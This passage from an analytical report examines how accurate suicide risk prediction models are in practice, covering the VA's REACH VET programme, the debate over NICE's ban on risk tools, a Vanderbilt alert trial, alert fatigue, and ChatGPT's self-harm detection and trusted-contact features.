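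The list had 35 places for every death, but the model missed nearly everyone who died because it ranked them below some 6,000 people who did not. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* sorted 2,842 patients who died by suicide by their REACH VET scores. Only 13.7% were in the top 1%, and 35.8% were in roughly the bottom three-quarters. On those figures, a list ten times as long would still find only about 25 of the 179 deaths, among some 63,000 flagged patients. It would probably find fewer, since the study included only people with clinical notes from their last weeks, who are likely to have had higher scores than those with no recent contact. No model could rank perfectly, because some of what leads to a suicide has not yet happened when the model runs.

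Still, flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients (confidence interval 12 to 31), though this estimate is based on only about 17 deaths. A random list of the same length would include one death about every six months.

The PPV of 0.054% is also easy to misread because it covers only 30 days, while the PPV of 0.07% for deaths that Ross and colleagues required for phone follow-up covers a year. About 0.085% of the flagged patients would die by suicide within the year if their risk fell to the average for VA patients right after the 30 days, and about 0.65% would if it stayed the same. So the old model probably met the requirement for deaths, provided that the calls work as well for veterans as Ross and colleagues assumed. For attempts and deaths combined, its 30-day PPV of 5.2% is already above what they required for therapy.

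Harris and colleagues seem to have ranked all patients in one national list. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation from the VA's suicide prevention office, describes a programme that flags the top 0.1% at each facility. The programme's lists would therefore have contained somewhat different people, and a hospital with many very ill patients would have left out some whom a hospital with fewer would have flagged.

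### Retraining and replacing the model

*Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* used data from 2021 to test two ways to improve predictions for veterans in contact with the justice system. It trained all of its models to predict suicide attempts and deaths together.

| Model, tested on veterans in contact with the justice system | PPV | Share of cases missed |
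|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained on deaths (2018 data) | 6.8% | 71.9% |
| Retrained on all patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Retrained on this group only | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| Same, with four extra predictors | 12.1% | 53.6% |

Training on this group alone made a small difference that was not statistically significant. Adding predictors suggested by clinicians, including family discord and severe pain, did not help. The large gap is between the first two rows, which suggests that changing the target from deaths alone to attempts and deaths did more than tailoring the model to the group. However, the comparison is tilted toward the newer models, because the first row comes from Harris and colleagues' study of an earlier year, with a narrower definition of the group, and the retrained models were tested on the same data they were trained on. They still identified fewer than ten suicide deaths a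 month.

The VA has since replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, which McCarthy says went into use in June 2025. It has 650 predictors and draws on the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. A summary of *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk*, the study that presents it, reports that the new model identifies cases better and that risk is more concentrated among the people it flags. Harris and colleagues' figures are for the old model and don't measure the new one's accuracy.

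The update also responded to a complaint about fairness. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) recounts a 2024 investigation by the Fuller Project, a news organisation, which found that the old model gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. Version 2.0 considers military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, Black veterans made up 5.4% of those who died and 11.7% of living patients with the same scores, so the old model was already overestimating their risk relative to other patients. Removing race could widen that gap unless the new predictors offset this.

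### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Outcomes taken from records contain errors too. Without a note or witness to show that a death was intentional, a coroner or medical examiner may certify a suicide as an accident or as undetermined. Government Executive (2025) reports that some organisations consider the official figures for veterans a drastic undercount. Hospitals' own reports are even less complete. McCarthy notes that reports from VA sites identify only about one in three suicides among VA patients, so a study that relied on them would miss most of the deaths.

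Uncounted suicides cannot explain REACH VET's low accuracy. Suppose certifiers miss a third of suicides among both flagged and unflagged patients. The model's true PPV would then be 0.081% instead of 0.054%, and it would still miss 98.1% of suicides. The two rates probably differ, though. A history of attempts helps put a patient on the list and may also make a certifier more likely to call the death a suicide. If so, the model misses more than 98.1% of suicides.

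Records of attempts are even less complete, and the gaps are probably uneven, because staff are more likely to hear about an attempt by a patient they are watching. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* warns that the programme's extra attention may itself increase the number of recorded attempts. If the VA recorded every attempt by flagged patients but only half of those by everyone else, the model would actually have missed 92% of attempts, not 85.5%. This may partly explain why a model trained on deaths appears so much better at finding attempts.

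Hospitals also record some injuries as suicide attempts when they were not. A 2017 study in Spittal and colleagues' review examined 5,167 US patients and found that 37% had a diagnosis code for self-injury but had not attempted suicide. Some had been in accidents, some had harmed themselves without intending to die, and for others the intent was unclear. The VA supplements its codes with staff reports, so its error rate may be lower. But when a model is tested only against codes like these, some of the predictions counted as correct are for attempts that never took place. For 31 of the 53 studies, Spittal and colleagues could not tell whether the method of recording outcomes was likely to bias the results.

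### The dispute over low PPV

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told staff who treat people after self-harm not to use risk tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It also told them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. In 2025 NHS England extended this advice to all mental health practitioners.

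The ban was based on little evidence. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared the predictions of different kinds of hospital staff, and neither tested a statistical model. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience and saw no need to recommend further research. The 2024 US guideline for veterans and the armed forces treats the value of prediction models as an open question and a research priority.

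*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) identifies two objections behind such guidelines. Low PPV means an intervention aimed at flagged patients will intrude on many people who would never have died by suicide. Low sensitivity means most suicides occur among unflagged patients, and a falsely reassured clinician may turn these patients away.

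A risk tool's positive predictive value (PPV) measures how often it is right about the people it flags, who are usually a small minority. People often overlook this when they state the first objection. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which urged British training bodies to follow NICE, put the PPV of risk tools below 5% and concluded that they are "wrong over 95% of the time", which is true only of the people flagged.

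Defenders of the models reply that PPV is low for any rare outcome, and that preventive medicine routinely acts on small risks. Some of the standards that models have failed are also odd. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes a review that judged accuracy against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a tool that just met those targets would have a PPV of 0.16%. A typical model from the pooled cohort studies, with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would miss the sensitivity target but have a PPV of 0.9%.

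Spittal and colleagues apply a much higher standard and conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for allocating treatment. The only combinations of likelihood ratio and prevalence they consider clinically useful give a PPV of nearly 80%. By the threshold formula, that standard is right only if a false alarm does about three and a half times as much harm as flagging a true case does good. It might suit some coercive measures, but it is far too strict for a phone call. They also object that a cost-effective programme with low sensitivity would leave out many people who could have benefited. This is a good argument for a lower threshold or a longer list, but it does not justify withholding help from the people on the list.

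The two sides even interpret the same result differently. Simon's group found that the top 5% of scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A defender would note that cases were about nine times as common in this top 5% as on average, while Spittal and colleagues emphasise that most cases fell outside it.

The second objection, about false reassurance, is strongest when a service uses a low score to refuse care. REACH VET adds outreach for the people it flags, and suicidal patients it doesn't flag still receive the VA's standard care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that denial of care is a valid concern, but say there is no evidence on whether tools cause more of it than current practice.

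Kessler and colleagues ask whether clinical evaluations are any more accurate, and the limited evidence is not encouraging. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, followed patients after a standard VA assessment. Patients whom clinicians judged to be at intermediate acute risk had 1.39 times the comparison group's suicide risk over the next year. Two single items on the form, suicidal ideation (1.63) and past psychiatric hospitalisation (1.68), had higher ratios than that overall judgment, though the margins of error overlap. Asking patients about suicidal thoughts is not enough either, since McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in VA data occurred among people who had screened negative. These figures cannot be compared directly with REACH VET's ratio of 19 because the groups and follow-up periods differ.

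Neither 2025 review can settle this point. The Oxford reviewers excluded studies of unassisted clinical judgment, and Spittal and colleagues compared the models with older risk scales, finding the two about equally accurate. The reviews support the critics' points that most flagged patients will not have the outcome, that typical models miss more than half of cases, and that most of the research is poor. They also support the defenders' points that a few models rank new patients well and that the low PPVs largely result from low prevalence. Both groups of reviewers have a stake in the answer. Fazel helped develop OxMIS. Spittal's co-author Greg Carter led the Australian and New Zealand guideline against sorting patients by risk, and another co-author, Nav Kapur, co-wrote both studies that NICE relied on.

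The comparison with unaided judgment also misses part of NICE's position, because NICE tells clinicians not to sort patients by their own estimates of risk either. It wants staff to assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. That is feasible because these patients are already seeing a clinician, and offering all of them help is easy to justify because about 16% will harm themselves again within a year. The VA has over six million patients and cannot assess them all every month, and most are not seeing anyone about suicide in a given month. It has to choose whom to contact, and it could not do that under a rule against ranking patients.

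## What happened when clinics acted on model alerts

A model's accuracy on old records does not show whether patients will do better once staff act on its flags. Patients in REACH VET, the alert program with the longest track record, received a little more care and had fewer documented suicide attempts, but two evaluations found no effect on suicide deaths.

### REACH VET's effect on patients

Each month, a coordinator at every VA facility checks which patients have entered the top 0.1% of predicted suicide risk and tells their clinicians. The clinicians are supposed to review the patient's treatment, get in touch, and offer extra help such as a safety plan, a written list of things to do and people to call in a crisis. The share of flagged patients whom staff reached rose from 32% in March 2017 to 61% in December 2018.

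A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the benefit of such a programme, because people tend to enter the top tier at a bad moment, for instance after a stay on a psychiatric ward, and many would improve anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, published in 2021, used two extra comparisons to account for this. It ran the algorithm on records from March 2014 to December 2015 to find 36,604 patients whom the programme would have flagged if it had existed. In both that period and the programme period, it also tracked patients who ranked just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. For every group, it compared the six months after a patient entered the tier with the six months before.

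| Change in the share of patients with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Most of the 10-point fall would have happened without REACH VET. Its estimated effect is 2 percentage points, the gap between the two differences.

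The evaluation's headline figure, a "5% reduction" (also in percentage points), is larger and comes from adjusting for age and sex. It is hard to see why that adjustment would more than double the effect, since the two top-tier groups had average ages of 49.8 and 49.4 and were both over 90% male. It also doubled the estimated effect on new safety plans. Some of the increase may come from converting the output of non-linear statistical models into percentage points. The 2-point estimate seems safer, but it is still uncertain because attempts were already following slightly different trends in the groups before anyone entered a tier. It could also understate the benefit, because staff may record more of the attempts made by patients they are watching.

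Over six months, the programme led to about one extra completed appointment for every three flagged patients, and to slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among flagged patients with no safety plan in the previous two years, 17% received one within six months, up from 13% before the programme. Such a small change in care is unlikely to have a large effect on deaths.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, looked for an effect on suicide deaths over two years. They compared patients in the top risk tier with patients just below the cut-off, both before and after the programme's launch. Patients in the top tier died by suicide more often in both periods. The gap should have narrowed if the programme was saving lives, but it did not.

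| Follow-up | Suicide rate in the top tier relative to the tier below, before launch | Same ratio after launch | After ÷ before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) |
| 12 months | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) |
| 24 months | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |

The last column gives the programme's hazard ratios, where below 1 means fewer deaths. All three intervals include 1. The 24-month result is compatible with anything from a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. The 12-month interval, taken literally, rules out a reduction of 10% or more, but this assumes the gap between the tiers would have stayed the same without REACH VET. If the VA was also doing more for patients just below the cut-off in those years, the programme would look less effective than it was.

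The 2021 evaluation was also too small to reliably detect a 10% reduction in suicide deaths. Of the 30,288 flagged patients, 84 died by suicide within six months. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would have lowered the count by about eight, but chance alone could easily move it by 18 in either direction, and the other three groups in the comparison vary by chance too. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to observe a 10% difference in suicide risk over 12 months, and REACH VET flagged 40,816 in its first 22 months.

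They suggest that the programme may prevent attempts but not deaths because people who die by suicide are older, more often male and more often physically ill than those who attempt it and survive. That is possible, but the effect on attempts may also be partly an artefact, or there may be an effect on deaths too small to detect.

The six-month death rate among flagged patients was 0.28%, four times the yearly risk that Ross and colleagues required for phone follow-up, so REACH VET's patients easily meet that threshold. It is still unclear whether the follow-up prevents suicides. Even if it prevented every suicide among flagged patients, the VA's total would hardly change. Harris and colleagues found that 98% of suicides in the following month occur among patients the model does not flag.

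### How many alerts a threshold produces

REACH VET limits its workload by flagging a fixed share of patients, but a system that sends an alert whenever a high-risk patient arrives for an appointment has no such limit. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts After Implementation of Risk-Prediction Model*, counted the alerts that the seven-system model for suicide attempts would have sent over one year at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 4.3 million members. They applied the model to 1.4 million mental-health visits.

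| Cut-off | Median alerts per weekday | Staff time at 15 minutes each | Median alerts if limited to first visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 162 | 40 hours | 2 |
| Top 1% | 14 | 3.5 hours | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 | 1 hour | 0 |

The staff time is a rough conversion based on the 15-minute evaluation in Ross and colleagues' model. At the 5% cut-off, sensitivity was 41.3% and PPV was 6.4%, so about ten of the 162 alerts on a typical day would have been followed by an attempt within 90 days. Kline-Simon and colleagues give no sensitivity for the higher cut-offs. A manager choosing a threshold needs to know both how much work a higher one saves and how many more cases it misses, but the study shows only the first.

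The fall from 162 alerts a day to 14 is also steeper than expected. A cut-off at the top 1% of scores should produce a fifth as many alerts as one at the top 5%, or about 32 a day. One possible explanation is that the cut-offs were scores taken from the population on which the model was built, and fewer Kaiser patients reached them. Whatever the cause, a service that borrows a "top 1%" cut-off from elsewhere should count how many of its own patients exceed it before telling staff how many alerts to expect.

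Limiting alerts to first visits cut the number from 162 to 2 a day. Repeat alerts for the same patients explain only part of this eightyfold drop, because patients averaged only five or six visits each. Most high scores probably came from frequent visitors, many of whom would have scored below the threshold at their first visit. A first-visit rule therefore misses people whose risk rises later. A better rule would alert the first time a patient's score crosses the threshold. It would produce more than 2 but fewer than 162 alerts a day, but the study does not report how many.

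It is also unknown how many of these alerts would have given the clinician new information. All the visits were for mental health, and a psychiatrist would recognize without an alert that a patient who attempted suicide last month is at risk.

### The Vanderbilt trial

Some illnesses that neurologists treat, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but neurologists are less likely than some other clinicians to be thinking about it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from August 2022 to February 2023. These clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When patients checked in, a model used their diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic data to estimate their risk of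 attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the system randomly gave the clinician one of two alerts.

The interruptive alert was a pop-up that the clinician had to answer or dismiss. The passive alert was a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score" and opened the same pop-up when the clinician hovered over it. Both led to a form for a standard suicide-risk interview. The trial had no group without alerts, so Walsh and colleagues compared its documented assessments with those for similar patients a year earlier.

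The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert | A year earlier, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The published summary reports "18-fold higher rates" of screening, but that figure is an odds ratio (17.7, confidence interval 6 to 49). The rate was about 11 times as high. More importantly, the 42% figure is based on clinicians who clicked to say they would screen, and only about half of them left any record of doing so. Some may have asked the questions without writing anything down, and others may have clicked to dismiss the pop-up. The 22% figure is more trustworthy and is nearly three times the previous year's rate.

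The passive alert unexpectedly did worse than no alert at all, possibly because of how assessments were counted. All 74 documented assessments in the trial came from visits where the clinician had also used the alert to say that they would screen. If assessments by clinicians who ignored the alert were not counted, the trial's figures are too low compared with those from the earlier year, when a search of the notes would have found any assessment. Alternatively, clinicians who had got used to pop-ups may have taken the absence of one as a sign that the patient was safe. This was possible because the same clinicians could receive both kinds of alert, but the trial did not test it.

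The 2% threshold came from an earlier silent run of the model, reported in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). The run scored 77,973 patients in Vanderbilt's hospital, emergency and day-surgery departments and sorted the predictions into eight tiers. In departments that did not screen everyone, the highest tier began at a score of 2% and contained a tenth of all predictions. The threshold therefore marked the top tenth of scores and was not derived from the harms of misses and false alarms. Nor does a score of 2% correspond to a real risk of 2%, since only 29 of the 6,517 predictions in that tier (0.45%) were followed by an attempt within 30 days.

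A 2% threshold may still be sensible when the action is a short conversation. The silent study estimated that a face-to-face screen takes about one minute, so screening everyone in the tier would take less than four hours for each patient who went on to attempt suicide. But a clinic would be making a serious mistake if it took the scores literally and used the same threshold to trigger a more burdensome intervention.

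### The events that never appeared

In the 30 days after each visit, the trial recorded no suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal ideation, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness in either group. Walsh and colleagues do not compare this result with the model's predictions. The average predicted risk was 3.4% among the 267 patients in the interruptive group and 3.3% among the 294 in the passive group, which implies about 19 attempts in total. If those predictions were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 million.

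Successful prevention distorts a model's measured accuracy, but it cannot explain this result. The passive group also had no events, even though clinicians screened hardly anyone in it.

Miscalibration explains most of the gap in attempts. At the 0.45% rate from the silent run, 561 patients would be expected to make about 2.5 attempts, rather than the 19 implied by the scores, with roughly an 8% chance of none. That chance would be higher if neurology outpatients are at lower risk than people in hospital, which seems likely. On these figures, the scores were at least seven times too high.

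The absence of suicidal ideation is harder to explain this way. In the silent run, staff recorded ideation within 30 days in 4.3% of cases with scores above 3.2%. If even a third of the trial's patients scored that high, about eight of them should have had such a record, and the chance of none would be about one in 3,000. When asked directly, 4.6% to 11.6% of adults who come to emergency departments for non-psychiatric reasons report suicidal thoughts, according to estimates cited in *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026). It is very unlikely that none of 561 patients in the top tier of a risk model had such thoughts. More probably, some did, but nobody at Vanderbilt asked or they told a clinician somewhere else.

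Miscalibration therefore probably accounts for most of the missing attempts, and incomplete records for much of the missing ideation. The trial was not designed to test whether the alerts helped patients, and its results do not show whether they did.

### Alert fatigue

The 71 Vanderbilt clinicians saw 289 pop-up alerts in six months, or only about four each. Even so, they declined to screen in most cases. They would probably decline more often if alerts interrupted them several times a day.

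*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 studies of prediction models in clinical use, for conditions such as sepsis and blood clots. Fourteen studies discussed alert fatigue, which the review defines as an inadequate response to alerts because of their frequency and the burden they add. Of those 14, 11 used interruptive alerts.

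Researchers usually measure how clinicians respond to alerts by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without taking the recommended action. For drug-interaction warnings, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events and improve patient safety* (2025) reports override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. The most relevant example comes from the Mayo Clinic, where an interruptive alert prompted hospital nurses to request a suicide assessment for patients with suicidal ideation. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this alert appeared 141,431 times in the first half of 2023, about 780 times a day, and that nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

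This alert came from a bad fixed rule, not a risk model. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else. It also appeared after the nurse had completed a suicide assessment, and the nurse could not act on it from within the alert itself. The nurses were probably right to dismiss most of these alerts. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true ones.

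Clinicians who override an alert may still have paid attention to it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert for the Management of Hypertension in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure, most often because they planned to measure it again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors said that some alerts they closed at once had still been useful reminders, but that they did not notice others at all, especially passive ones. A few said they had become careful again after making a mistake, but that this did not last.

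Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns to reduce preventable adverse drug events* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. But the nurses described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and busier wards may produce both more alerts and more overrides.

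There is almost no evidence about what happens when clinics act on alerts from suicide models. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents Using Electronic Health Records*, found no study that had measured alert burden or set a threshold with staff workload in mind. Their review covered only five models, all for adolescents and none in clinical use, so it could hardly have found any measurements of alert fatigue. Kline-Simon's group had already counted alerts for adults, but those counts don't show how clinicians respond to alerts over months or years.

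Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, more than half of whom said they already received too many automated alerts. Their concerns about suicide-risk alerts included alert fatigue, which came up in seven groups, and liability, which came up in all ten. Many feared being blamed if they did not admit a flagged patient who then attempted suicide. This fear matters for setting the threshold, because a false alarm does far more harm than the designers assumed if it leads a doctor to send the patient to an emergency department instead of asking a few questions, as intended.

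A correct alert may also be less beneficial than assumed, because it can prevent an attempt only if the clinician who receives it has something effective to offer. Only two of the ten groups mentioned a safety plan or a similar brief intervention when they discussed what they currently do for patients at high risk.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, but it reduces sensitivity. Most alternatives are meant to remove only the alerts that carry little information.

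Fixing or removing bad alerts should come first. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, so a hospital may cut the load substantially by repairing a few of them. One academic hospital in the 2025 drug-safety review withdrew a system that produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, and the redesigned version produced 75% fewer. Other alerts draw attention away from even a well-made suicide alert, so its designers have an interest in getting the bad ones fixed or removed.

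Suppressing repeat alerts is appealing for suicide risk because high scores tend to persist. In the New South Wales study by Jones and colleagues, fewer than a tenth of each month's flags were new. A system could suppress alerts after a clinician has assessed a patient, then alert again if the score rises sharply or a set period passes. The blood-pressure alert had a "remind me next visit" button, which doctors used 14.6% of the time. A tenth of those deferrals were by people who pressed it more than once. Waiting until the next visit is tolerable for blood pressure but may be too late for a patient at risk of suicide in the next 30 days, so a deferral for suicide risk ought to expire within days or pass the case to someone else.

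Tiered alerts keep the pop-up for patients at the highest risk and show a passive icon for the rest. Al-Juhani and colleagues recommend tiers along with a cap on the number of alerts per shift. At Vanderbilt, however, clinicians screened only 4% of the patients with passive alerts. A hospital that moves half of its flagged patients from pop-ups to icons has in practice raised its threshold, and should expect to miss most of those patients. Clinicians in Boston seem to have understood this problem. Someone in seven of the ten focus groups there said that the system should push risk information to clinicians, while someone preferred to look it up in only two.

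Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for each override, and some use software that learns which alerts a clinician tends to ignore and stops showing them. The 2026 review of drug alerts found that these methods had been shown to be feasible only in single-hospital studies. Software that hides ignored alerts seems a poor fit for suicide risk. If a doctor always dismisses suicide alerts because the subject is uncomfortable, the software will learn to hide them, and that doctor's patients will lose whatever protection the alerts gave.

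REACH VET avoids interrupting visits by giving the list to a coordinator whose job includes following it up. In December 2018 it had 6,624 flagged patients at 141 facilities, or about 47 per facility, and clinicians completed a care review for 87.5% of them. The Vanderbilt pop-up led to a documented assessment in 22% of visits. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and VA clinicians had nearly two years to get used to theirs. But a monthly list suits a risk that changes over weeks, and a doctor seeing a neurology patient has other things to discuss. However, the coordinator has to find the patient afterwards, and even at its best the VA failed to reach about four in ten.

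### Trials under way

A trial now in progress may show whether giving clinicians a risk score prevents suicide attempts. MedPath's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System to Prevent Suicidal Behaviors* describes a plan to enrol 4,000 patients who come to an emergency department with a psychiatric problem. The researchers randomize whether each patient's clinician sees the score, then count attempts over the next six months. MedPath lists the trial as recruiting. The trial does not need a million people because it measures attempts and enrols patients at high risk. If 10% of the patients whose clinicians do not see a score attempt suicide, a trial of this size has a good chance of detecting a fall to about 7%.

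In Catalonia, López-Fernández and colleagues are building an alert for people who come to emergency departments for reasons other than self-harm, using records of nearly three million visits. An advisory group that includes clinicians, carers and people who have experienced suicidal crises will help decide what score should trigger an alert and what staff should do next. The project will end with a prototype that no emergency department has used on patients, and its main results are due in spring 2027.

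## What live chatbots and school monitors report

Hospital researchers can count the patients a model flags and look up what happened to them, but chatbot companies and schools monitor far more people and often can't learn their outcomes. Most of the figures they have released are about how many users talk about suicide or how many alerts staff receive. One audit of real conversations comes closer to measuring missed cases.

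### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. By the time OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and the same share would be about 1.35 million.

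OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither this figure nor the earlier one can be calculated from the other, because the earlier one counts people rather than messages and leaves out implicit signs and milder thoughts.

OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its figures a lot. Suppose its figure of 1.2 million was the number of users a classifier flagged. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who showed no signs of planning or intent, about 0.1% of all users would be false positives, and only a third of the 1.2 million would really have shown those signs. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, more than nine in ten would be real cases. At that rate, if it also missed half of the real cases, the true number would be about 2.2 million. OpenAI did not say whether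 it had corrected its estimate for either kind of error. Its clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% doesn't measure the estimate's accuracy, because they were judging ChatGPT's replies and not the users' messages.

OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It did not say how many false positives it tolerates or what share of unsafe conversations it finds.

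ABC7 News also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. This seems to be a misreading of a 91% score on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI says error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. For live conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI gave only a relative figure. Replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common after an update, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

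### What happens after ChatGPT flags someone

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. This classifier blocks content rather than alerting people, but the trade-off is similar. A lower threshold blocks more harmful replies and also more harmless ones, such as an answer to someone worried about a friend. OpenAI also said that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations, when the model's safety training may degrade. Adjusting a classifier's threshold would not fix that degradation.

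A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts for parents. The trusted-contact feature for adults followed in May 2026.

| | Parent alerts (2025) | Trusted contact (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Adults who nominate another adult, who must accept within a week |
| First step | Automated system detects possible self-harm risk | Automated system detects a serious self-harm concern |
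| Notice to the user | None described | ChatGPT says it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them |
| Human review | Small trained team | Small trained team, aiming to finish in under an hour |
| Message sent | Email, text and push alert, unless the parent has opted out | Email, text or in-app notice with the general reason and a link to advice, but no chat details |

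When the parent alerts began, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that they were expected to arrive hours after a flagged conversation. A one-hour review would be much better for someone in immediate danger, but OpenAI's announcement of the trusted-contact feature gives that time only as an aim and doesn't report how long reviews take.

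Human review can raise PPV a great deal, but it lowers sensitivity somewhat. Suppose that a million users have enrolled and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at serious risk in a given week. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send the reviewers 1,350 true cases and 9,985 false alarms, a PPV of 12%. If the reviewers pass on 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms, the contacts receive 1,579 notices, and 68% of these are warranted. But the system now catches 72% of the people at risk instead of 90%. An overworked team would probably miss more true cases and pass on more false alarms.

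Spending five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. If the review team is small, then either few of these people have a contact or a linked parent, or the threshold for review is much higher than the one behind the estimate, or both.

Users who have not enrolled get no such alert, however accurate the classifier is. If one in ten adults at risk had nominated a contact, the system in the example would lead to a notice for about 7% of all adults at risk. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up. Waiting for the contact to accept the invitation makes this worse. Asking users to nominate a contact when they first open an account might therefore prevent more misses than improving the classifier would.

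OpenAI accepts sending parents false alarms because it considers it better to act than to "stay silent". Meta made the same choice for its Instagram alerts. OpenAI has been more cautious about involving the police. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. By the end of September, it was working out when to contact the emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

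### Risk that builds up over several conversations

A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss a person whose messages are worrying only in combination. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries" to address part of this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an apparently ordinary question on Wednesday, the note may lead ChatGPT to withhold some details and suggest help instead.

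OpenAI tested the update on simulated conversations designed to be difficult. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations with the model GPT-5.5 Instant.

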